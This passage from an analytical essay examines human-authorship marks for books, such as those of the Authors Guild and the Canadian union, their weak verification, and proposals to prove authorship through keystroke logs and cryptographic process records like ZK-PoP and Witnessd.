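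The identity check is meant to stop scammers from registering books under invented names. It can show that the person who signed is Jane Smith, but not that she wrote the book.

### Marks in Britain and Canada, and marks with a review

Other organizations run similar schemes, and some of them ask for more than a signature.

| Mark | Who can register a book | What the mark rests on |
|---|---|---|
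| Human Authored, US Authors Guild | Authors of books published in the United States, and approved publishers | Identity check and signed licence |
| Human Authored, UK Society of Authors | Members, for books published since 2020 | Signed legal declaration |
| Human Authored, Writers' Union of Canada | Members, for books published since 2020 that they wrote alone | Signed legal declaration |
| Books By People | Publishers that have joined | Review of how the book came to be written |
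| Verify My Writing | Authors who pay for a scan | Score from a detection program |

The Society of Authors started its scheme at the London Book Fair in March 2026. By September, more than 1,400 authors had joined and registered over 2,000 books (Dillon 2026, *Human Authored*). The society hopes to admit illustrated works and, later, authors who are not members.

The Canadian scheme opened in November 2026. Its definition is narrower than the Guild's, under which an author certifies only that one or more humans wrote the book. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* requires a text "created by you as sole author" through your own "skill, labour, and judgment". The union therefore excludes coauthored books and anthologies, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, though translators can register their translations. Like the Guild, it accepts AI for spelling, grammar,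 research and outlining. But it also describes the scheme as assurance that an author wrote the work "without the use of generative artificial intelligence", which is more than its own definition requires.

Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* describes a different approach, in which a publisher joins, answers questions about its AI policies and registers its titles. The organization then reviews each title using "creation accounts, manuscript history, and signature analysis". Books that pass receive a mark with a code that readers can scan. The organization does not explain what signature analysis involves. Britain's Intellectual Property Office has approved the scheme's regulations, but this approval does not show how many machine-written books the reviews would catch.

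A manuscript history is better evidence than an author's word, but reviewers can accept one too easily. In September Boréal defended Orélien by citing the successive versions of his novel. A month later, after an outside analyst had examined the working versions, Boréal no longer believed him. A brief review that checked only that the drafts existed would have passed the book.

Verify My Writing runs a text through Pangram and awards a seal if it scores at least 95 out of 100, regardless of the author's account of how it was written. If the score were the percentage of words written by humans, a 90,000-word novel could contain 4,500 machine-written words and still pass. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* covers this service and two older ones. For $50 a year, the Authenticity Initiative gives a seal to authors who pledge not to use AI. Authortegrity planned to count a book as human-authored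 if a human had written at least half of it, but its app has been on hold since at least January 2026. So a book could qualify for one mark and not another, even if everyone agreed on how it was written.

### A ghostwritten memoir

The Guild's rules are easiest to apply to a book that one person wrote from beginning to end, but many books are not written that way. If a ghostwriter composes a politician's memoir from interviews without using AI, the text meets the Guild's definition, and the mark on the cover accurately certifies that a human wrote it. But many readers would probably take the mark to mean that the politician wrote the book.

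The Guild requires each author to sign, but neither its current FAQ nor an earlier version mentions ghostwriters, so it is unclear who must sign for a ghostwritten book. If "author" means the named author, a politician with a ghostwriter signs alone and gives a warranty about sentences she did not write. If it means whoever composed the text, the ghostwriter has to sign too. The public database lists authors' names, so the ghostwriter's signature could reveal work that a confidentiality clause was meant to hide. It is also unclear who should sign for *Nineteen Steps*, because the cover named only Millie Bobby Brown but an American trade listing also credited Kathleen McGurl.

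The publisher could register the memoir instead, because the Guild lets approved publishers certify books in bulk. The FAQ does not say whether each book's author must sign as well. If authors don't have to sign, the publisher could vouch for the memoir even though neither of the people who know how it was written had promised the Guild anything.

The politician could protect herself by asking the ghostwriter for the same promise she gives the Guild. Ghostwriters already warrant that their text contains no plagiarism, so a clause about AI would be a small addition. The Guild's published rules don't require such a clause.

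Under the Canadian definition, the politician could not truthfully register the memoir, because she was not the sole author of the text.

### A novel that an editor cut heavily

Suppose a novelist delivers 100,000 words and her editor, who uses no AI, cuts 40,000 of them and writes two new endings, much as Gordon Lish did with Raymond Carver's stories. The book would still meet the Guild's definition, and the mark would certify that humans wrote it, but readers would learn nothing from it about the cuts or the new endings. Only the novelist would sign, unless the editor counted as a coauthor, and the rules set no threshold for that.

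In an earlier version of its *Human Authored FAQ*, the Authors Guild told authors to judge whether AI had edited a book too heavily by asking whether a human editor who made the same changes would have a claim to copyright or coauthorship. They were to ignore the well-known cases in which publishers' editors "substantially rewrote books" without claiming credit. Those cases show how much one person can change a book without being called an author, so ignoring them made the comparison simpler than publishing is. The current FAQ replaces this rule of thumb with the question of whether the tool is "adding text or appreciably changing text" or only correcting errors.

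Neither wording deals clearly with deletion. If a language model had made the same cuts and the novelist had written her own endings, she would still have written all 60,000 remaining words. But the Guild also limits the text that AI may have "modified", and cutting 40% of a novel modifies it, even if every surviving sentence stays the same. Two honest novelists could therefore disagree about whether the rule lets them sign. The Canadian union accepts any assistive use of AI "that does not generate text", which seems to allow a machine to make the cuts.

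### An editor who used AI without telling the author

In the remaining example, which Ballard says happened to her, a freelance editor puts several chapters through a language model and returns them without mentioning it, and the author registers the book. The mark would then certify something false, although the author signed in good faith. The Guild requires her signature but asks nothing of her editor.

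The Authors Guild's statements differ on whether an author is liable for AI-generated text she didn't know was in her book. According to the Guild's FAQ, using the mark on a book with AI-generated text breaks the licence, with no exception for an author who did not know. Warranties ordinarily work this way, since the person who gives one is responsible if it is false, even if she believed it. But Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, wrote in a letter that authors are liable if they register a book they know contains AI-generated text. Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, printed the letter in full.

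Under a clause of the January 2025 licence quoted by Writer Beware, an author whose book fails to meet the requirements must "immediately cease all use of the Mark", whether or not the Guild has told her about the problem. If the Guild asks, she must also inform distributors and customers. An author who doesn't know what her editor did would not know to stop, so she could be in breach for years. The clause does not settle whether she would also owe damages.

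A commenter on Friedman's article described how hard it would be to vouch for a manuscript that had taken years. The author might not know whether the first editor used AI, or remember whether she used a chatbot to rewrite a paragraph in the third draft and then deleted the chat. She can reduce the risk of a mistake by having each editor sign a statement about AI and by keeping both the file she sent and the file that came back. Comparing the two files would show which sentences had changed, but not whether a person or a program had changed them.

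The Canadian union tells authors that they are making a legal declaration "based on your knowledge of your own process", and it will not advise them on individual cases. Such a declaration is closer to what an author can know than a warranty about every word. But an author could keep her declaration honest by never asking whether her editor used AI. A detection program might catch AI text that the editor added, because it scores the wording whoever supplied it, but it could also wrongly flag an author who had used no AI.

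### Friedman's objections and the Guild's reply

When the Guild opened its scheme to everyone in March 2026, Friedman objected that certification without independent verification "is not meaningful". She worried less about scammers than about established authors who are not fully honest about how they use AI. After talking to small presses that run their authors' work through Pangram, she guessed that 25% to 50% of books contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text, with nonfiction at particular risk. This rough estimate is based on a few conversations and includes AI assistance that the Guild would allow as well as generated text that it would not.

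Friedman also doubted that the mark was worth having. She knew of no study showing that certified books sell better, and publishers did not seem eager to certify theirs. She thought the mark might appeal mainly to writers who felt angry or insecure. Others had complained that the Guild was labelling the wrong books, since readers might assume that a machine wrote any book without the mark. Friedman disclosed that she is a member of the Guild and has a marketing partnership with it, so she had some reason to soften her criticism of the scheme.

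Rasenberger agreed that labelling AI-generated books would be better. The Guild had pressed for it, but Congress had not acted. Amazon asks for disclosure but doesn't publish the answers. Members wanted a way to distinguish their books in the meantime. The Guild would adopt a detection program if it found one accurate enough. Rasenberger thought most authors were honest and few would risk liability of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for a false certificate.

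That deterrent depends on the chance of being caught. If a false declaration would cost an author $300,000 but only one in a thousand came to light, the expected cost would be $300. The Guild's budget weakens the threat further. Rasenberger wrote that any lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild has no litigation fund. At $10 a title, the Guild would need 10,000 registrations to pay for one $100,000 lawsuit, not counting identity checks or staff. Sending warning letters and asking retailers to remove books would cost it less.

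If Friedman is right to doubt that the mark would increase sales, she has less reason to worry about dishonesty, because an author has little reason to lie for a mark that sells no extra books. But if readers came to value the mark, as Friedman's copyeditor said she would value a reliable signal, authors would be more tempted to cheat.

### The comparison with publishing contracts

The Guild's main defence is that publishing already relies on unverified promises. In an ordinary publishing contract, the author typically guarantees that the book is her own original creation and that its factual claims are accurate to the best of her knowledge. According to the Guild, no publisher checks these statements independently before signing, and no one would call such a contract "merely an honor system".

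The Guild is right that a promise can be useful even if nobody checks it, because it gives honest people a reason to be careful and makes it easier to act against dishonest ones. But a publishing warranty is a private promise that decides who bears the loss if something goes wrong, and the publisher has read it and knows that nobody has checked it. A reader in a bookshop sees a logo with the words "Human Authored" around a human silhouette, which doesn't explain that the author certified the book herself. Writer Beware calls honour-system marks deceptive for this reason. That seems too harsh, since the Guild openly explains how its mark works, but few people will read an FAQ before buying a novel.

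A broken warranty of originality is also easier to detect, because a copied chapter has a source and an owner with a reason to complain. Generated text, like a bought essay, usually has no source to find, and the author often controls the drafts and chat histories that could expose it.

Rasenberger compared the mark with food labels and Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances. A laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, whatever the manufacturer says. The Guild has no equivalent test for whether a human wrote a novel, so it relies on authors' promises.

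Publishers have become less willing to rely on promises alone. Some of the small presses Friedman spoke to use Pangram on work by authors they have already signed. OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how Minotaur, part of Macmillan, cancelled a contract for an unpublished novel by Jerry Valade. Detection tools had raised suspicions, and Minotaur was worried about copyright because it could not verify that the manuscript was authentic. A signed warranty was evidently not enough to make up for that. Boréal had said in mid-October that a publisher should stand by its authors without asking for evidence, but it held that position for only one week.

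John Degen, who worked on the Canadian scheme, accepts that such a mark proves nothing. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (Degen, 2026), he calls the declaration a promise to the reader. He reports that close to a hundred authors had registered by the morning after the launch. He also objects to people who put prize-winning books through detectors and publish the results, and says that many of their early targets have been emerging authors of colour. He had registered his own crime novel, *Seldom Seen Road*, with the British scheme in May. He writes that he has years of drafts to support his declaration but no interest in competing to prove that he is human.

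## Records of the writing process as evidence

A process record is evidence that someone saves while writing a text, such as the years of drafts that John Degen has kept. Most writers keep such records haphazardly, if at all. Boréal had only Thélyson Orélien's word for what happened before the manuscript of his novel arrived. Several researchers and programmers now propose recording the work deliberately, so that nobody has to infer afterwards who wrote what.

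The argument for doing so rests on how little a finished text can reveal. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, starts from the simplest question, whether a person or a machine produced a text $x$. Write $P_H(x)$ for the probability that a person would produce exactly those words and $P_M(x)$ for the probability that a machine would. If the two sources are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

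$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\min\{P_H(x),\,P_M(x)\}$$

Suppose a one-sentence apology has three possible wordings, which people choose 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and a language model chooses 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The smaller percentages for each wording add up to a 70% overlap, so if people and the model wrote equal numbers of these apologies, even the best possible detector would be wrong 35% of the time. Longer texts may overlap less, but they still don't fully show how they were written. A writer might take an outline from a machine and compose every sentence, or rewrite a machine's draft until none of its wording remained.

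Schnell wrote his own paper with a chatbot's help. In September 2026 he asked it whether anyone could ever identify an AI-written essay with certainty. The chatbot proposed structures and titles and generated parts of the early drafts. Schnell chose the direction of the argument, corrected errors and rewrote most sections. He writes that we can know who wrote the paper because he recorded its history, but readers have to rely on his account of that history. His account is fairly good evidence, since an author has little reason to exaggerate a machine's share.

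### What the records contain

A revision history is a series of saved versions. *The twenty-first century*, by Bekius and Van Hulle, uses the example of *Het paradijs* ("Paradise"), a retelling of the creation story by the Flemish author Bart Moeyaert, who kept 24 versions. In a version from early March 2010, God narrates and mentions the tree of knowledge for the first time. An apple appears five days later. On 10 March a man takes over as narrator, and the tree and the snake disappear. The files show what changed from one version to the next, but not the order in which Moeyaert made the changes or what he tried and deleted in between.

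A keystroke log fills in those gaps. *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) used a log with a numbered entry for every key press or mouse action. Each entry records when the key went down and came up, the pause since the previous action, the cursor position and the exact change to the text.

Inputlog, a program from the University of Antwerp, collects similar data while a writer uses Microsoft Word, and saves a copy of the document at the start and end of each session. The Flemish novelist Gie Bogaert used it for *Roosevelt* (2016), which took 422 sessions and 277 hours, according to Bekius's *The Reconstruction of the Author's Movement Through the Text*. The English novelist C. M. Taylor recorded the writing of a novel with software apparently designed for employers to monitor their staff. The software took a screenshot every few seconds but did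 not record where in the document each keystroke fell, which makes his revisions harder to reconstruct.

### From first words to final form

Bekius follows one of Bogaert's sentences through the log. The sentence is about a man who can sometimes get more for a work of art than he asks, but never wants to.

| What Bogaert did | What the screen showed |
|---|---|
| Typed two words ("Sometimes both") | Soms beiden |
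| Went back and typed between them | Soms krijgt hbeiden |
| Went back again | Soms kan hij meer krijgt hbeiden |
| Continued from the middle of "krijgt" | Soms kan hij meer krijgen dan wat hij voor zon' kunstwerkje vraagtt hbeiden |
| Fixed a typing error and deleted the leftovers | Soms kan hij meer krijgen dan wat hij voor zo'n kunstwerkje vraagt |
| Added a second clause | … maar dat wil hij niet. |
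| Changed "niet" (not) to "nooit" (never) | … maar dat wil hij nooit. |

Someone copying a finished sentence would have no reason to start with "both" and then abandon it, so the log is good evidence that Bogaert worked out the wording while typing.

A log can also show how changes in different parts of a text are connected. In 2020 the Flemish author David Troch logged his work on "Mondini", a story about a man who has lost his partner and daughter while fleeing from drought. The second paragraph describes how people used to behave. In the earlier version they greeted each other, chatted and perhaps invited each other for a drink. On 19 August, in his fifteenth session, Troch had them flirt, offer each other a glass and end up in bed. He then named the narrator's partner Evelina in the tenth paragraph, where the narrator imagines that she has gone out for cigarettes, and immediately went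 back to the second paragraph to add that people winked at each other and shared a cigarette. Eight days later he wrote that Evelina had offered the narrator a cigarette just as she did after her first wink, which turned the general description into a memory of how the couple met.

Bekius and Van Hulle infer that rereading the sentence about Evelina led Troch to mention the cigarette in the second paragraph. The order of the changes makes this likely, but they acknowledge that the log cannot show what Troch was thinking. It also would not show whether a friend had suggested the idea.

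### Composing and copying at the keyboard

In *Understanding the keystroke log*, Conijn, Roeser and van Zaanen (2019) looked for general differences between composing and copying in two sets of keystroke recordings. In one, 36 people copied a fable of 652 characters and wrote emails of about the same length or longer. In the other, 128 students on an academic writing course in English, their second language, copied a fable of 850 characters and summarized a journal article in 100 to 200 words.

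| Compared with copying | Writing an email | Writing a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between keystrokes | 3 ms shorter | 11 ms shorter |
| Average time between words | 36 ms longer | 208 ms longer |
| Average time between sentences | 74 ms longer | 1,057 ms longer |

The average gap between keystrokes barely changed, probably because most gaps fall inside words, where speed depends mainly on typing skill. When people composed, they paused longer between words and sentences and deleted more. These differences were much larger for the summary than for the email, so a threshold based on one kind of writing could give wrong results for another.

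Crossley and colleagues tried to distinguish composing from copying automatically. They collected almost 5,000 essays that online workers had written in up to 30 minutes, before ChatGPT existed. They picked 500 of the better ones and paid workers to copy them. Their classifier was right 99% of the time. Composers paused more before words and sentences, inserted more text and revised more. But different people did the composing and the copying, at different times, so the classifier may have picked up other differences between the groups. The copyists also had no reason to hide that they were copying.

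If 5% of students had copied out their essays, as in the example of bought essays, and the classifier were 99% accurate for both groups, about 16% of the students it flagged would be innocent. Crossley and colleagues report that an earlier classifier was right 78% of the time on the emails and copied fables. At that rate, about 84% of the flagged students would be innocent.

In *Detecting contract cheating using learning analytics* (2019), 62 participants composed an essay, retyped it and typed out an essay they had not written. Composing was slower, with longer pauses and shorter bursts of typing, and the researchers could distinguish it from both kinds of copying. But an honest writer who types up her own handwritten draft may leave a typing record much like that of a student who types up a bought essay.

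### Who typed and who composed

A keystroke log records typing at a particular machine. With an account name or a witness, it may also show who typed. It does not show who composed the words, because a person can type out what someone else has dictated, drafted or sold to her. Mary Shelley, for example, copied out Percy's works by hand. A writer can also compose a text without typing it. If Dostoevsky had dictated to a secretary using Inputlog, the log would have recorded her typing.

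Researchers have questioned whether typing rhythm alone can prove that someone composed a text (for example, Condrey, 2026, *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*).

David Condrey, who works for a company called Writerslogic, published two designs in 2026 that surround the typing data with cryptography.

### A proof that keeps the log private

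The first design, ZK-PoP, relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, describes how it would work:

1. A program on the author's computer records her typing and, about every 30 seconds, calculates 12 measurements from it, such as how much the gaps between keystrokes vary.
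2. It also runs a calculation that nobody can speed up by using more machines, which shows that real time has passed.
3. It produces a short proof that each measurement lies within the normal human range, that the checkpoints are in order and that they belong to the changing document.
4. A publisher checks the proof and learns only whether each checkpoint passed.

The program hides its private numbers in commitments. To commit to a time $t$, it publishes $C=g^{t}h^{r}$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is a random secret. Because of $r$, $C$ could conceal any time, but the author can't later claim a different one without solving a very hard mathematical problem. Dividing two commitments gives

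$$\frac{C_2}{C_1}=\frac{g^{t_2}h^{r_2}}{g^{t_1}h^{r_1}}=g^{\,t_2-t_1}\,h^{\,r_2-r_1}$$

This is a commitment to the time that passed between them. The author can then prove that the interval was between, say, 25 and 120 seconds without revealing when she was working.

A valid proof would certify that a human composed the text, but not which human. Condrey left identity out to protect privacy, and suggests adding an ordinary digital signature where a publisher needs a name. A politician's memoir could therefore pass even if a ghostwriter typed every word.

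Condrey has built a prototype that takes 23 seconds to produce the proof for an hour's writing on a laptop. The claim that it can recognize human composition is much less certain, because the tests used simulated sessions based on existing typing data. In one test, adding the privacy protection reduced accuracy from 97% to 94%. Condrey writes that the data for that test came from 143 students, but reports only ten writers for the same collection in the paper on typing behaviour. None of the collections includes typing records of writing known to involve AI assistance. Condrey also found that the basic version would accept nearly every session from the more capable simulated forgers, and proposes extra checks.

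The design's very low odds of accepting a forgery come from multiplying the chances of passing each of 120 checkpoints in an hour, but the same multiplication would hurt honest writers. Each measurement must fall within a range meant to cover 99.7% of people. If an honest writer's measurements varied independently and as widely as the population's, she would pass any one checkpoint 97% of the time, but all 120 only about 2% of the time. Most people's typing is probably steadier than that, but someone with an unusual style might fail repeatedly. Allowing some failures would make the system easier to fool.

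Condrey proposes a study of at least 200 real writers and tests in which independent teams attack the system. Until someone carries these out, the only figures come from the system's designer.

### Tying dated drafts to typing

The second design, from *Witnessd* (Condrey, 2026), links each state of a document to physical typing. The program delays each keystroke it samples by 0.5 to 3 milliseconds, too little for the writer to notice. It calculates the delay from a secret number, the keystroke's position in the sequence, the typing rhythm and a hash of the document at that moment. Anyone with the secret number can later recalculate the delays and check that they match.

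The program also sends hashes to outside timestamping services, including one that uses the Bitcoin blockchain. This guards against backdating of the kind Craig Wright attempted. An outside timestamp proves that a draft existed by a certain date, and nobody can obtain one for a date that has already passed.

Condrey wants anyone who challenges the record to make a claim specific enough to investigate, such as that the author changed the clock between 14:00 and 14:47, rather than that the whole record might be fake. Condrey does not claim that the record is impossible to forge.

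A valid Witnessd record would show that typing took place and that the document passed through certain states by certain dates. Condrey states that the record does not show that the typist came up with the ideas, and that someone who types out a chatbot's answer produces valid evidence.

In Condrey's tests, the program accepted all 1,000 valid records and rejected all 30,000 false ones. These results show that the software calculates correctly, but not whether it can establish authorship. The mathematical proof of security also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the secret, but the person a publisher is most likely to doubt is the author, whose own computer stores it.

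### Verified Text

Evan Czaplicki, who created the Elm programming language, wants a record that identifies the writer. *Old Books and Verified Text* (Czaplicki, 2026) defines Verified Text as text "known to have been produced by a specific author". He starts with Danish schools that are returning to oral and handwritten exams, where a teacher watches the student work, and looks for a chain of evidence that could reach a book's readers centuries later.

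Under his proposal, a text editor would keep the full history of the document, and the computer would sign each action together with the time and the identities of the device and the author. The editor might forbid pasting from other programs. Because people would try to fake such histories, the law would also protect the label "Verified Text", as it does trademarks.

A signature can prove only that someone used the key, as in the dispute over Satoshi's identity. Schnell also points out that a valid signature does not make a record true or complete. The legal part therefore matters most. Like the Authors Guild's mark, it would rely on authors' fear of the consequences of lying, but an investigator would have far more to examine.

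Czaplicki dislikes that his own plan would let other people read his drafts. He writes that some first drafts would be a lifelong embarrassment. He wonders whether a trusted body could check the record, or whether a technique could verify it without revealing the contents. Condrey's first design is an attempt at such a technique, but it hides what an investigator would need in a dispute. Boréal's analyst or Books By People's reviewers would learn much less from a bare "accepted" than from the drafts. An author could publish only the proof and keep the log in case of a challenge, but she would have to store the log safely for years.

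### What recording would cost

Condrey writes that the typing patterns in keystroke logs can reveal fatigue, stress and early signs of Parkinson's disease, and can identify a person from one document to the next. Condrey also argues that European law treats these patterns as sensitive biometric data. An author can freely agree to keystroke logging for a research project, as Bogaert did. A student whose university demands a log has less choice, and in the first design Condrey assumes that institutions will treat a missing proof as a failure. Condrey leaves open whether they should.

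Some people's typing would not fit the expected pattern. Condrey lists writers with motor impairments, blind people who use screen readers, older people, children, people working in a second language and those who write in scripts such as Arabic or Japanese. People who dictate produce no keystrokes while composing.

Many people also still write by hand. Ian McEwan wrote much of the first draft of *Atonement* in large green notebooks, so a log of him typing it up would have missed most of the creative work. Bogaert worked out almost all of *Roosevelt* in a paper notebook before he started logging. He also pasted in passages he had written elsewhere, so even 277 hours of recording missed some of his writing. Condrey estimates that the system would mistake about 4% of genuine writers for copyists, but the rate could be much higher among people who type up handwritten drafts.

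Other people can also contribute to a text outside the recorded software. If Raymond Carver had worked on a computer that logged his typing, the log would have shown him typing phrases that Gordon Lish had added by hand to an earlier draft. A complete history would also need records from editors, translators and researchers, and Condrey leaves documents by several people to future work.

None of these systems helps with books that already exist, because nobody can create a keystroke log afterwards. Even ordinary drafts may be scarce. For *De schepping* ("Creation"), a children's book from 2003, Moeyaert had only one file with the text and another with two revisions. If, say, 98% of honest authors have no keystroke log for their older books, and 100% of dishonest ones have none, a missing log multiplies the odds of dishonesty by only about 1.02. Readers who came to expect a record might still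 hold its absence against authors who have none.
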